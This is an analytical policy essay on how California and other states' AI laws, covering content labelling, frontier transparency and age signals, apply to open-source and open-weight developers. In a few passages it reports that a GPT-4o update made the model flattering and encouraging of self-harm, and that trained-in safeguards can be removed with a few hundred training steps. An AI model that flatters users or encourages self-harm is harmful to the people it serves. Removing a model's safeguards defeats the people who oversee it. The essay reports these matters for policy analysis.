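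Under the current wording, she is probably a covered provider herself, since the act covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a publicly accessible system. The act doesn't say how much someone has to change a model to have produced a new one. The European Commission's one-third test would leave her out, but California has no equivalent. She could argue that she only modified someone else's system and should count as a licensee, but with penalties of $5,000 a day, relying on that argument would be a considerable risk.

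To comply, she could publish a small program with the weights that labels each image by default. The label must include her name, and the act doesn't specify whether a username is enough. She no longer has to build a detection tool and can link to someone else's if it can read her labels. Many of her users will load the weights into other image-making programs, where her code won't run. She could reasonably argue that she has no technically feasible way to label those images.

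She also has duties when other people change her version. Suppose at 9 a.m. on a Monday she finds another user has posted a copy without the labelling code. If that user is identifiable, she has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to end the user's permission or send a notice. Apache 2.0 doesn't let her end the permission, so she sends the notice through the site. If she sends it at the deadline, the user has until 9 a.m. the next Monday to restore the labels or stop using and sharing the copy, and must tell her which. If she hears nothing, she has to report the user to the Attorney General. It isn't clear whether someone known only by a username counts as identifiable.

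From January, the hosting site will also have to stop offering the altered copy if it knows about it, unless the user restores the labels. Reporting the copy to the site would give it that knowledge. Someone could make the same complaint about her own model, so she should keep the labelling program in the same repository as the weights, where the site can easily find it.

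## Why exempt open-source projects, and where does the case weaken?

The case for exempting open-source projects is easiest to accept for someone like the volunteer in Oregon, who gives away a model that draws plants and could owe California $5,000 a day. But Alibaba and Meta also let people download their models' weights, so an exemption for everyone who does this would cover them. Most of the arguments for exemption are strong for a small project that publishes everything but weaker for a large company that publishes only weights.

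### Openness as a substitute for disclosure

Transparency laws exist to get information out of developers, so they may seem unnecessary for a project that already works in public. EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models, argued along these lines in a position paper on the EU's draft AI Act, saying that the transparency and reproducibility of open science help to make AI safe and accountable. *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the argument to open-weight models because outsiders can inspect and modify them.

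But weights alone reveal little about how the developer trained the model or what its own safety tests showed, so the argument depends on what else developers publish.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, measured how much developers publish about pretraining, the main training run before any fine-tuning. They checked 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 yes-or-no criteria. They classed 14 releases as fully open. In these, the developers also gave outsiders substantial access to training code and data, or enough information to reproduce the work.

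| | Open-weight releases | Fully open releases |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 27 | 14 |
| Average score out of 24 | 5.19 | 16.07 |
| Range of scores | 1–10 | 14–18 |
| Size of training data disclosed | 23 | 14 |
| Training code available | 0 | 14 |
| Enough information to reproduce the training data | 0 | 14 |
| Training data broken down by subject | 0 | 3 |
| Training data broken down by language | 2 | 0 |

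Part of the difference comes from how the comparison was made, because access to code and data determined a release's group and also earned it points. Still, EleutherAI's argument has good support when developers publish their code and data as well as their weights, but much less when they publish only weights.

Developers can also become less open over time. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases in ten families and found that scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in six. DeepSeek's score dropped from 6 to 3 across the sampled releases. If a law exempted developers because they usually disclose this information voluntarily, regulators would have no way to stop such a decline. Only two of the 41 releases met the criterion for reporting the computing power used in the final training run, so outsiders often can't confirm whether an open model has passed a legal threshold.

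Those criteria don't cover safety testing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, does cover it. IBM and AI21 Labs, which publish their flagship models' weights, averaged 81. The three best-known open-weight companies, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the average of 41 for all 13 companies. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, according to Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

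The next table shows the share of indicators that seven of the companies met in three categories.

| Company | Flagship model's weights | Basic information about the model | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | Open | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | Open | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 0% | 60% | 80% |
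| Google | Closed | 0% | 20% | 40% |

Publishing a model's weights almost unavoidably reveals its size and architecture, and the open-weight companies do well in that category. But apart from IBM, those in the table disclose little about risks and safeguards, the main concern of the frontier laws. Of the 13 companies, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat a risk test.

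These scores describe the companies' flagship models in 2025, before California's frontier law took effect, and they leave out non-profit developers. A low score means a company published little, though it may have tested more than it disclosed. But the argument for exemption depends on what developers publish, and the most influential open-weight companies publish little about safety.

### The cost for volunteers and small firms

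In 2022 the EU's member states considered extending the draft AI Act to open-source general-purpose models. In an analysis for the think tank Brookings (2022), Alex Engler warned that the resulting legal liability would undermine the development of these models. He preferred to regulate anyone who used a model for something dangerous, whether or not it was open source, and to leave publishing models unregulated. According to VentureBeat's *EU AI Act's possible open source regulation sparks Twitter debate*, the linguist Emily Bender asked how people could still pretend that innovation didn't need regulation to steer it away from harmful practices.

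Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small developer's budget. IBM told Wan and colleagues that one of its Granite models, with 8 billion parameters, cost about $10 million to develop. If safety tests and paperwork cost $2 million, they would add 20% to the cost of that project, but only about 1.4% to the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations, which would be roughly $140 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. The graduate student who spent $1,700 fine-tuning a model on legal documents couldn't pay for them.

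A compute threshold solves most of this problem. The American frontier laws already do not cover small open projects, so an exemption for open models would help only developers above the threshold, most of which have had more than $100 million to spend on a training run. A non-profit with donated computing is a harder case because it might have a frontier model but very little cash. However, it would have only the basic duties under the state laws.

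This works only if legislators set the threshold high enough. David Evan Harris, a scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, and former Meta employee, supports thresholds but suggests some very low ones. In *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (2023), he proposes treating a model as higher-risk if it meets any one of several criteria, such as costing more than $100,000 to train or having more than 10 billion parameters. IBM's final pretraining run for its small Granite model cost about $2 million, 20 times Harris's cost threshold. Under his proposal, many university laboratories and start-ups would have to register their models and submit to independent audits. California's content-labelling law has no size threshold, so the argument about cost is much stronger against that law than against the frontier laws.

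In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025), a former lawyer for the non-profit laboratory Ai2, opposes a general exemption because copyright infringement and privacy violations remain unlawful even when a developer gives the model away. Atkinson would protect only genuine non-commercial research that met strict conditions, which is similar to New York's exemption for academic research. Law and Krier, two policy researchers at Google DeepMind, favour lighter rules for open models than for commercial ones, but would still require evaluations to limit the risks of open models.

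In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi compares special treatment for open-source AI to charitable immunity, a discredited legal doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits over harm they caused. The comparison is a good response to developers who want similar immunity because they share their work for free. It is less relevant to transparency laws, which require developers to publish information but not to compensate people for what others do with their models.

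### Duties that follow knowledge and control

Derek Slater, whose essay covers both open-weight AI and California's age law, doesn't want a blanket exemption either. He argues that a developer's duties should match what it knows and controls, and that laws shouldn't broadly require developers to monitor and control what others do with their work. Under this principle, an open licence wouldn't excuse a developer from duties it could perform, but the law wouldn't impose duties that open distribution makes impossible.

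Exempting open-weight developers only where they lack knowledge and control would remove fewer duties under the frontier laws than they might hope. Until it publishes the weights, an open-weight laboratory has as much knowledge and control as a closed one. It chooses the training data, can run any test it likes, and decides whether to release the model, so it can write a safety framework, assess catastrophic risk and publish a transparency report. Once the weights are public, it no longer knows who is running the model and can't stop them. It can still report incidents it hears about, but it can't search for them on other people's computers.

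California's content-labelling law moved towards Slater's principle when SB 1000 let providers send a notice instead of revoking a licence.

Someone who modifies an open model may know more about the new version than the original developer does. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "Safety Card" to account for this. Anyone who significantly modified a model would document the changes and rerun the safety evaluations. They could refer to the original card but not copy it word for word. This would divide the work sensibly, though a hobbyist might not be able to afford the tests.

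### The decision to release

An open-weight developer chooses to give up control of its model, knowing it can't get that control back. This is central to Harris's case against exemptions. He calls a release "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society" because the developer can't recall the model if someone later finds a dangerous flaw.

One of his examples is Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 with a 27-page guide to responsible use. Other people soon removed its safety features and published the result as "Llama 2 Uncensored". Another is GPT-4Chan, a model that its creator trained to produce hate speech. Hugging Face eventually took it down, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

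A developer can roll back a closed model, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, recall that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it also released, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

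Slater links to Harris's article as an example of people mistaking openness for a lack of safety. This is a little unfair, because Harris says that not all open models pose a threat and that almost every rule he would want for open models should also apply to closed ones. The two agree more than their essays' titles suggest. Slater points out that open projects can run safety tests and document their work, so requiring both before release would be consistent with his principle.

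Harris and Slater disagree more about what happens after release. Harris would hold developers liable for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", including misuse they couldn't observe or stop. Hosting platforms would share some of that liability and have to collect safety documents from developers. Slater's principle is hard to reconcile with holding a developer responsible for everything strangers do with its model. Harris can answer that the developer could have foreseen this loss of control. That is a good reason to require a careful risk assessment before release, but a weaker reason to hold the developer responsible for every later misuse.

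A developer can also learn more about a model while it still controls access to it. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release, in which the developer first offers the model to a small group or through its own servers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights only later. If testers find a serious problem, the developer can fix it or keep the model closed. The American frontier laws don't require staged release, although the transparency reports they do require would be more useful if developers could describe several months of real use.

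### Whether harm depends on the model or its use

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) question the focus on models in *AI safety is not a model property*, using phishing as an example. A phishing email can look like an ordinary work message that asks someone to open a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. To prevent this use, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails as well. Spam filters and lists of dangerous websites work better, whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or no model at all.

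They therefore want to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. With other researchers, they found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities but substantial risk in the creation of non-consensual intimate images.

Later evidence supports their concern about images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Developers can train such models with far less computing power than the thresholds in the frontier laws, so some of the best-documented harm from open weights falls outside those laws. Content-labelling rules and bans on particular uses are more relevant to that harm.

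The finding on cybersecurity is probably out of date. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the information was already on the internet and that laboratory work was the real obstacle. Laboratory work is still an obstacle, but these companies no longer thought it was enough protection on its own.

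Narayanan and Kapoor limit their main argument to misuse and say it applies less strongly to other failures. The frontier laws also cover models that escape human control or deceive their developers. Deployment affects these risks too, but a tendency to deceive can come from training, and the developer is best placed to look for it.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Safeguards in the model are especially important when its weights are open. A company that runs a closed model can add filters, monitor requests and suspend accounts, but anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can remove the filters, so only the safeguards that the developer trained into the model have a chance of lasting.

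### How durable are the safeguards?

Safeguards trained into a model usually don't last long against someone who wants to remove them. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, or use unlearning to suppress dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues found that further training could often undo both within dozens of steps, where each step is one small update to the weights. In tests by researchers who hadn't designed the safeguards, the most resistant methods withstood several hundred steps. Even if a model resisted thousands, an attacker might need only minutes of computing and tens of dollars.

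Harris would let developers publish powerful open models once they could show that nobody could repurpose them to cause harm. Given these results, no highly capable model could currently meet that condition, so the condition would work much like a ban above his thresholds. A law requiring developers to test and report how easily people could remove the safeguards would be less drastic.

Developers have had more success with leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Knowledge that a model never learned is difficult to recover. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best on whole scientific fields. It works less well on general behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and it was ineffective in one experiment with gpt-oss. A filtered model could also still answer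 dangerous questions if the user supplied a relevant textbook or paper.

Developers have to filter the data before training, while they still have complete control of the model. People who download the weights can't add this protection for everyone else, and they may not know whether the developer tried to filter the data. This weakens the case for exempting open-weight developers from reporting on their safeguards.

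An open-weight developer also needs to test what its model can do after others have altered it. Otherwise it may measure only how well the model refuses requests, which is the behavior users can most easily change. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running this kind of test before release. The frontier laws require large developers to describe their risk assessments but don't explicitly require them to test altered models.

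### How far open models trail closed ones

A model well behind the frontier should add less risk, since people can already use something better. Casper and colleagues put the gap between the best open-weight and closed models at 6 to 12 months. This figure comes from work published in 2024 and 2025, including a study by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI, so the gap may be different in late 2026.

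The gap between closed and downloadable models gives governments and companies time to strengthen their defences, but only if closed laboratories report the dangerous capabilities they discover. If the gap were six to 12 months, a capability discovered in January might appear in a downloadable model between July and the following January.

An open model behind the frontier may still add meaningful risk. A closed model with the same abilities may be acceptable only because its provider can monitor users and block them, and the open model has no such protection. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that monitoring is a possible safety advantage of closed models, but say that developers had published too little for anyone to know how well it works. If it works badly, the open version adds less risk.

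Marginal risk also depends on which open models are already available. The first open model that can give expert help with a dangerous task may add a great deal of risk, while the tenth adds very little. If the law exempted them all, nobody would have to assess the first one before its weights became public. Developers of later models would have a better case for lighter duties if they could point to earlier assessments.

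### Which arguments apply to operating systems?

The argument that openness provides transparency matters less for operating systems than for frontier models. The frontier laws require developers to find out whether a model is dangerous, whereas California's age law required operating-system providers to build a feature and wasn't meant to reveal how their systems work. Open code would still help a little, by letting outsiders check that an age signal contains only the user's age bracket.

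The cost argument is stronger for operating systems than for frontier models. California's original act had no size threshold, so a volunteer project could have had the same duties as Apple. A compute threshold would make no sense for an operating system, and a user threshold would be hard to apply to Debian, which can't count its users. Legislators needed another way to protect small projects, and a licence is easy to check.

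The best case for the exemption is that open-source projects don't know who will use their software and can't control how others change it. An AI laboratory can test its model before releasing it, but testing wouldn't tell Debian how old a future user is. Debian also couldn't keep an age-related feature in place, because anyone may publish a version without it. Slater argues that age rules can still apply where companies have the necessary infrastructure and a relationship with the user.

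Harris's point about irreversible releases is weak when applied to operating systems. Nobody can recall an old copy of Debian, but a copy without an age signal doesn't give anyone a new way to cause mass harm. A teenager could install Linux to avoid sending the signal, which would leave a gap in the law's coverage. Any harm would come from a particular app or website rather than the operating system, so the argument that harm depends on use is also more convincing for Debian than for a powerful AI model.

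These arguments support exempting Debian, but not every product with a qualifying licence. The maker of a locked phone that runs only open-source software controls how customers set it up and could easily ask for a child's age, yet California would probably exempt that maker. Colorado's stricter conditions fit the arguments better because they take such control into account. A frontier law that copied California's licence test would make a more serious version of the same mistake, because it would exempt a laboratory from assessing its model before release, the only time when the laboratory could still decide to withhold it.

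## How have open-source communities responded?

The open-source campaigns that most clearly changed the law in 2026 concerned age signals and content labels rather than frontier models. Some groups negotiated wording with legislators, others published open letters, and the developers of one phone operating system said they wouldn't comply. The groups also disagreed about whether the laws conflicted with open-source licences and whether an exemption was worth having.

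### System76 and the Colorado exemption

System76, a Colorado company that sells computers with Linux preinstalled, played a large part in the first exemption. It makes its own Linux distribution, Pop!_OS, and FOSS Force's *The Quiet Clause That May Save Linux From Age‑Verification Laws* estimates that it has about 50 employees. FOSS Force thought compliance costs would probably have driven System76 and its rival Tuxedo out of Colorado and California, whereas Dell and Lenovo could have absorbed them or gone back to selling only Windows. Someone installing Debian at home faced much less risk, because the states were likely to pursue companies that sell or support devices.

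Carl Richell, chief executive of System76, met Senator Matt Ball, a co-author of Colorado's bill, on 9 March 2026. That evening Jeremy Soller (2026), the company's principal engineer, relayed Richell's account to an Ubuntu mailing list in *On the unfortunate need for an "age verification" API*. According to Richell, Ball himself had suggested leaving open-source software out of the bill. Richell hoped to move fast enough to influence California too, where he expected amendments.

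System76 then worked on the wording with other local developers and people at Red Hat, a large Linux company. They exchanged drafts with legislators, looked for gaps, and prepared for objections they might face in committee. They sought an amendment covering open-source operating systems and apps, code repositories such as GitHub, and containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, according to It's FOSS's *A Linux Hardware Maker is Convincing Colorado to Leave Open Source Alone*. Colorado's final act exempts open-source operating systems and apps if people can install modified versions, and it doesn't treat code repositories as app stores.

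Richell also shared notes and draft language with lobbyists and community members in California. In System76's *Colorado and California Exempt Open Source from Age Attestation*, he writes that some of this language ended up in California's law. Both states' clauses describe the required licence in the same words, which supports his account. California's bill contained those words by 18 May, about two weeks before Colorado's governor signed that state's bill. But California didn't adopt Colorado's protection for app developers, so its law does less for volunteers who make an app such as a photo editor. It also left out Colorado's condition about modified versions, which makes its law more favourable to the maker of a locked phone.

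Richell mainly argued that open-source systems don't profile children, inject targeted advertising or use addictive designs, so an age signal would reduce privacy without making anyone safer. That may be true of Pop!_OS, but an age signal is supposed to change how apps behave. A 12-year-old who opens a commercial video app on Pop!_OS may see the same things as one using Windows. The better argument for his exemption is that volunteer projects don't know who their users are.

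### Statements from open-source organisations

GitHub's *Why age assurance laws matter for developers* (8 May 2026) urged programmers to contact their representatives in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York, and to respond to a consultation on Brazil's child-safety law.

On 27 May, the Open Source Initiative issued a joint statement with the Apereo Foundation, which supports software for universities; the FreeBSD Foundation, which supports another open-source operating system; and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which organises security audits. *Open Source Organizations Weigh in on Age Attestation* (2026) warns that age rules could become so complex that only large proprietary vendors could take part. It also argues that harm to open projects would spread because 98% of codebases contain open-source code. That figure shows how widely companies use open-source components,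 but most components aren't operating systems, so it is weak evidence of how much damage an age rule would do.

The four organisations asked lawmakers to work with the open-source community, but didn't propose an exemption or any other wording. California's bill already had its exemption by then, so their statement was probably more useful to legislators in other states. The Open Source Initiative has since raised the issue abroad. According to its *Evolving How OSI Is Supervised*, it sent comments to Brazil's data protection authority on draft guidance for technology providers.

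Tom's Hardware links California's exemption to criticism of AB 1043 from EFF and Linux developers. Legislators later dropped the browser and website duties that EFF also opposed, but they kept the age-signal system.

EFF had also opposed an earlier California AI transparency bill, AB 412, which would have required developers to document the copyrighted works in their training data. Joe Mullin (2025) wrote for EFF in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* that the bill threatened small developers. In July 2025, legislators postponed it until the following year, which EFF called a significant victory.

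The Open Source Initiative has tried to influence the vocabulary that legislators use. On 29 May 2026, G7 digital ministers approved a shared set of terms for openness in AI, after a three-month partnership with the Initiative. The Initiative's *From G7’s Vision on AI Openness to EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package* describes the agreement, which doesn't exempt anyone. But a legislature that wanted to exempt "open" models could use the terms to distinguish developers that publish everything from those that publish only weights.

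### The coalition on California's labelling law

In late June 2026, GitHub announced that it had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image models, in asking for changes to SB 1000. They wanted legislators to remove the duty to revoke the licence of anyone who disabled a system's labels. They argued that California didn't need this duty because anyone who modifies and deploys a system already has their own duties under the act. They proposed an alternative from the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, under which, according to GitHub, it is enough for a developer to explain good practice to downstream users in its documentation.

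The coalition spoke up only after the Senate had passed the bill 33–1. For a hearing on 16 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) listed six organisations, none of them open-source organisations. Three supported the bill, three would support it if legislators amended it, and none opposed it.

Legislators nonetheless met the coalition's central demand by dropping mandatory revocation before they passed the bill, but they didn't fully adopt the lighter European approach. As Morrison Foerster explains, a provider still has to act when it knows an identifiable licensee has disabled the labels, so a paragraph in the documentation wouldn't be enough.

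The European comparison was somewhat persuasive. In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, from Senator Becker's office, the chairs of the working group on the EU code say its marking and detection rules align with California's. If California and the EU could agree on labels while treating licences differently, California's labelling system probably didn't need the revocation duty. However, the chairs' comment doesn't directly address licences.

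GitHub's announcement doesn't mention the removal of the million-user threshold, which was already in the June text. The omission is surprising because the change also greatly increased the number of models that GitHub and Hugging Face may have to stop hosting. The negotiations gave the volunteer in Oregon, who fine-tuned an image model on botanical drawings, a licensing rule she could follow, but the same act also gave her new labelling duties.

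### Kühn's case against the coalition

Some free-software advocates thought the coalition was wrong about licences. Bradley Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, accused its members of misdescribing open-source licensing to avoid work that would benefit their users. He wrote the piece for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free-software projects and defends their licences. Kühn considered the labelling act good policy on the whole because it would give people information and tools they should want from any AI company.

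He argued that the dispute was moot because widely used AI systems aren't free software. People usually reach them through a thin proprietary program that sends requests to secret software on a company's servers. He pointed out that GitHub hadn't named one system whose release the law had blocked.

This is a fair criticism of GitHub's own assistant, Copilot, but not of everything the coalition makes. In 2024 Black Forest Labs released the weights of its image model FLUX.1 schnell under Apache 2.0, so anyone can run the model without the company's servers. The licence on the weights conflicts with revocation whether or not the training data is open. The company hasn't published that data, so Kühn might still deny that the model is free software.

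Kühn also observed that permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor add terms. GitHub could release a model under the MIT licence with an extra clause ending the rights of anyone who disabled the labels. That would comply with the law, but the coalition also wanted to keep its licences open-source.

Under section 12 of the GPL's third version, someone who can't satisfy both the licence and another legal obligation may not distribute the software at all. Kühn concluded that the GPL therefore already covers a clash with California's law, since everyone in the chain would have to stop distributing. This removes the legal contradiction but is hardly a solution for a project that wants to keep publishing its model. He thought that if a court did find a conflict, a small addition to the licence could fix it.

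He also argued that SB 1000 fitted the GPL better than the existing act because it replaced "revoke" with "terminate", the word the GPL uses. But removing the labelling code doesn't breach the GPL. A reader replying to a Software Freedom Conservancy post argued that a licensor who terminated an open-source licence over a permitted change would itself be in breach.

Kühn's article appeared on 3 July. The Software Freedom Conservancy offered Californians a template letter to adapt and send to Senator Josh Becker, the bill's author. The final act gave each side part of what it wanted.

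| Issue | Coalition | Kühn | SB 1000 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and detection tool | Accepted the act's aims | Supported them | Required from providers of any size |
| Licence terms | Remove the duty to allow revocation | Add terms if necessary | No required terms, but providers must tell licensees their duties |
| A licensee disables the labels | Advice in the documentation is enough | Ending the licence is workable | End the licence or send a notice |

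### Refusing and preparing to comply

GrapheneOS is a privacy-focused operating system built from Android's open-source code. In March 2026 its developers said they would refuse to comply with age-verification mandates, according to Tom's Hardware. California's exemption means they won't have to act on that refusal there, though they might in Brazil.

A project that gives software away can refuse to comply more easily than a company such as System76, which would have to stop selling computers in any state whose law it wouldn't follow. But shops may not want to sell phones with a non-compliant system installed, and a fine could ruin a small project even if the state had trouble collecting it.

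System76 reached a similar position by negotiating exemptions in both states. Richell then announced that Pop!_OS and the company's desktop software, COSMIC, would not include age verification or age attestation.

Other developers prepared to comply. Soller sent his message about the Colorado meeting to a discussion about building an age interface for Linux, described in the thread's title as an "unfortunate need". The developers of systemd, a program that starts and manages other software on many Linux distributions, added a birth-date field to user accounts. System76 ignores the field because a username and a birth date together could identify someone. Each distribution can decide for itself whether to use the field, so no central authority had to settle the disagreement.

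### Could an exemption leave Linux users worse off?

In *Age verification exemptions for open source operating systems feel like Phyrric victories*, Thom Holwerda (2026) argued on the technology site OSnews that Linux users had celebrated the exemptions too early. He expects the owners of popular apps and services to fear legal trouble involving children and block systems that don't provide an age signal. Microsoft had announced an age interface for Windows three days before his article. If games and streaming services worked only on systems with such an interface, people would stay with Windows or macOS, and Microsoft and Google would benefit from their rivals' exemption.

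California's act doesn't require an app's developer to turn away a user whose system sends no age signal. A cautious company might do so anyway, because relatively few people use Linux on the desktop and blocking them could be cheaper than paying for legal advice. There is some precedent in gaming, where Epic Games declined in 2022 to support Fortnite on Valve's Linux-based handheld console, citing the risk of cheating. Nobody can test Holwerda's prediction about age signals until the act's duties begin in January 2027.

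If apps started to demand a signal, an exempt distribution could still choose to provide one, perhaps with the systemd field. Its volunteers would be responding to pressure from users rather than the threat of a fine, and could decide what to build and when. They would be better off than under the original act, but many would end up with the feature they had campaigned against. Holwerda doesn't want them to build it and wants voters to defeat age-verification laws altogether. He worries that open-source supporters will stop fighting once their own systems are exempt.

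### Open weights and the frontier laws

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. As Slater summarises it, they argued that downloadable models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and contribute to security. They asked policymakers to address genuine risks through targeted measures rather than sweeping restrictions.

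Nvidia and Microsoft, the two best-known signatories, have a commercial interest in open weights. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines needs chips, which Nvidia sells. If it prefers to rent machines, it can use Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft also owns GitHub, where many open projects keep their code, though it sells access to closed models too and so doesn't depend on open weights alone. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what volunteer developers want, although these interests don't make its argument wrong.

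The request is also broad enough that both supporters and opponents of the FRONTIER Act could agree with it. Supporters could call the act targeted because it covers only models above 10^26 operations, while opponents could call it sweeping because its emergency orders could reach much smaller models.

Open-source organisations were more specific about SB 1047, the California frontier AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. On 8 August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, supporting its goals but expressing concern about its wording. Newsom's main objection was that the bill judged models by size and cost rather than how people used them, so the veto wasn't a clear victory for open source.

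SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act give most open-source groups less reason to campaign, because their members don't train models near the compute threshold. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, treats SB 53's limited reach as its main strength. But SB 1047 also started with a threshold of 10^26 operations, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation. SB 1047 also had a shutdown requirement, which SB 53 lacks. That requirement might have led companies to stop publishing weights, which could have worried people who would never train a frontier model but hoped to build on one.

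Open-source groups will still have reason to take part in California's yearly review of SB 53's definitions. If the state lowered its compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the law would cover a new open-weight model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B.

### Who has time to read the bill?

Slater argues that open-source developers won changes to California's age and labelling laws because people with technical and legal expertise took part in the legislative process. Many projects don't have such people, he says. He calls this lack of expertise a capacity gap and expects it to matter more as legislatures take up more bills on AI and child safety.

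The campaigns fit his description. System76 had a chief executive who could spend months on a bill, a state senator willing to meet him, and help from Red Hat. The labelling coalition included a Microsoft subsidiary. Template letters and appeals to contact legislators make it easier for volunteers to object, but only after someone else has noticed the problem.

The change in SB 1000 was hard to notice. The volunteer in Oregon would have had to follow another state's bill about fake images, compare its definition of a provider with the one in the existing act, and see that the new definition no longer mentioned a million users. The bill took effect as soon as Newsom signed it, so if she first heard about it in the news, she may already have been breaking the law.

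## Who can gather safety evidence when no single company runs a project?

The frontier laws make whoever trained a model responsible for producing evidence about its safety. A collaboration of volunteers may lack the staff, budget and legal name that a company has, and the volunteers can't observe the copies that users run themselves.

### From BLOOM to training over the internet

The best-known precedent is BLOOM, a language model that a project called BigScience released in July 2022. Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 researchers, and French public bodies gave them computing time worth an estimated €3 million on a state supercomputer. BigScience had no legal form of its own, yet it published more about its work than many companies do. Its members documented the training data, posted the engineers' log of the training run, and tested the model for social bias. They didn't test whether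 it could help with weapons or hack autonomously, capabilities that few people expected from a model of that period.

BigScience trained BLOOM in one machine room, but later projects have spread training over the internet. In ordinary training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates over very fast cables. Newer methods make those exchanges rarer or much smaller, so normal internet connections can carry them. Prime Intellect, a start-up in San Francisco, used such a method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 chips at sites on three continents. In May 2025, another American start-up, Nous Research, began a larger run called Consilience.

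| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 3.9% | 0.39% |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Consilience (2025, as planned) | 40 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% | 4.8% |

Prime Intellect is known for decentralised training, but it trained INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, on a single cluster of 512 chips. It started from a Chinese laboratory's open model and trained it further for about two months. At the chip speed assumed earlier, this further training took roughly 10^24 operations, and probably less.

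All these figures are below both thresholds, but a well-supported collaboration could reach the EU's. About 800 chips running at the same speed would pass 10^25 in a year, and 8,000 would pass 10^26. Machines that communicate over the internet would take longer because they spend more time waiting for data from each other.

### What each duty depends on

Testing before release depends on a period when the model is finished but still private, which a project that trains in public may never have. If volunteers spend 200 days on a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and upload a copy every week, the model passes the American threshold on day 100. The next weekly copy is then a frontier model that anyone can download, and its transparency report is due halfway through training. Some decentralised methods also give each site a full copy of the weights, so the project couldn't keep the model private even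 if it stopped uploading.

Testing also takes money and experts. Osborne points to free tools, such as LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect, that let anyone run standard evaluations. But a project would still need biologists to judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, and researchers often restrict access to the most sensitive test questions. A volunteer project could run the cheap tests itself but would need a partner for the rest.

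A risk assessment is of little use unless somebody can delay or cancel the release because of it. In a volunteer project, this power usually belongs to the few people who control the official account, and a contributor who disagrees with them may be able to publish a copy anyway. Somebody also has to keep assessing and reducing risks after release. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) expects providers of systemic-risk models to do this throughout a model's lifecycle, from the main training run onward, including while the model is in use. People can still download BLOOM, although the BigScience workshop that created it ended in 2022.

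A volunteer project is least equipped to detect incidents. It has no logs of what people do with their own copies, and collecting them would take away the privacy that leads many people to run a model locally. Reporting is much easier, because once someone tells the project about an incident, the project needs only a form and a person willing to sign it. Volunteers could publish an address where people can send warnings and decide in advance who will read them. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover employees, so a volunteer who reports a danger against the project's wishes has less protection.

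Volunteers often keep good records because they discuss their work on public forums and store their code in public repositories, where outsiders can see decisions that a company would make in private. It is harder to find someone to look after those records. Illinois's engrossed bill would require large developers to keep audit reports for as long as a model is in use plus five years, but nobody can tell when the last copy of an open model has gone out of use.

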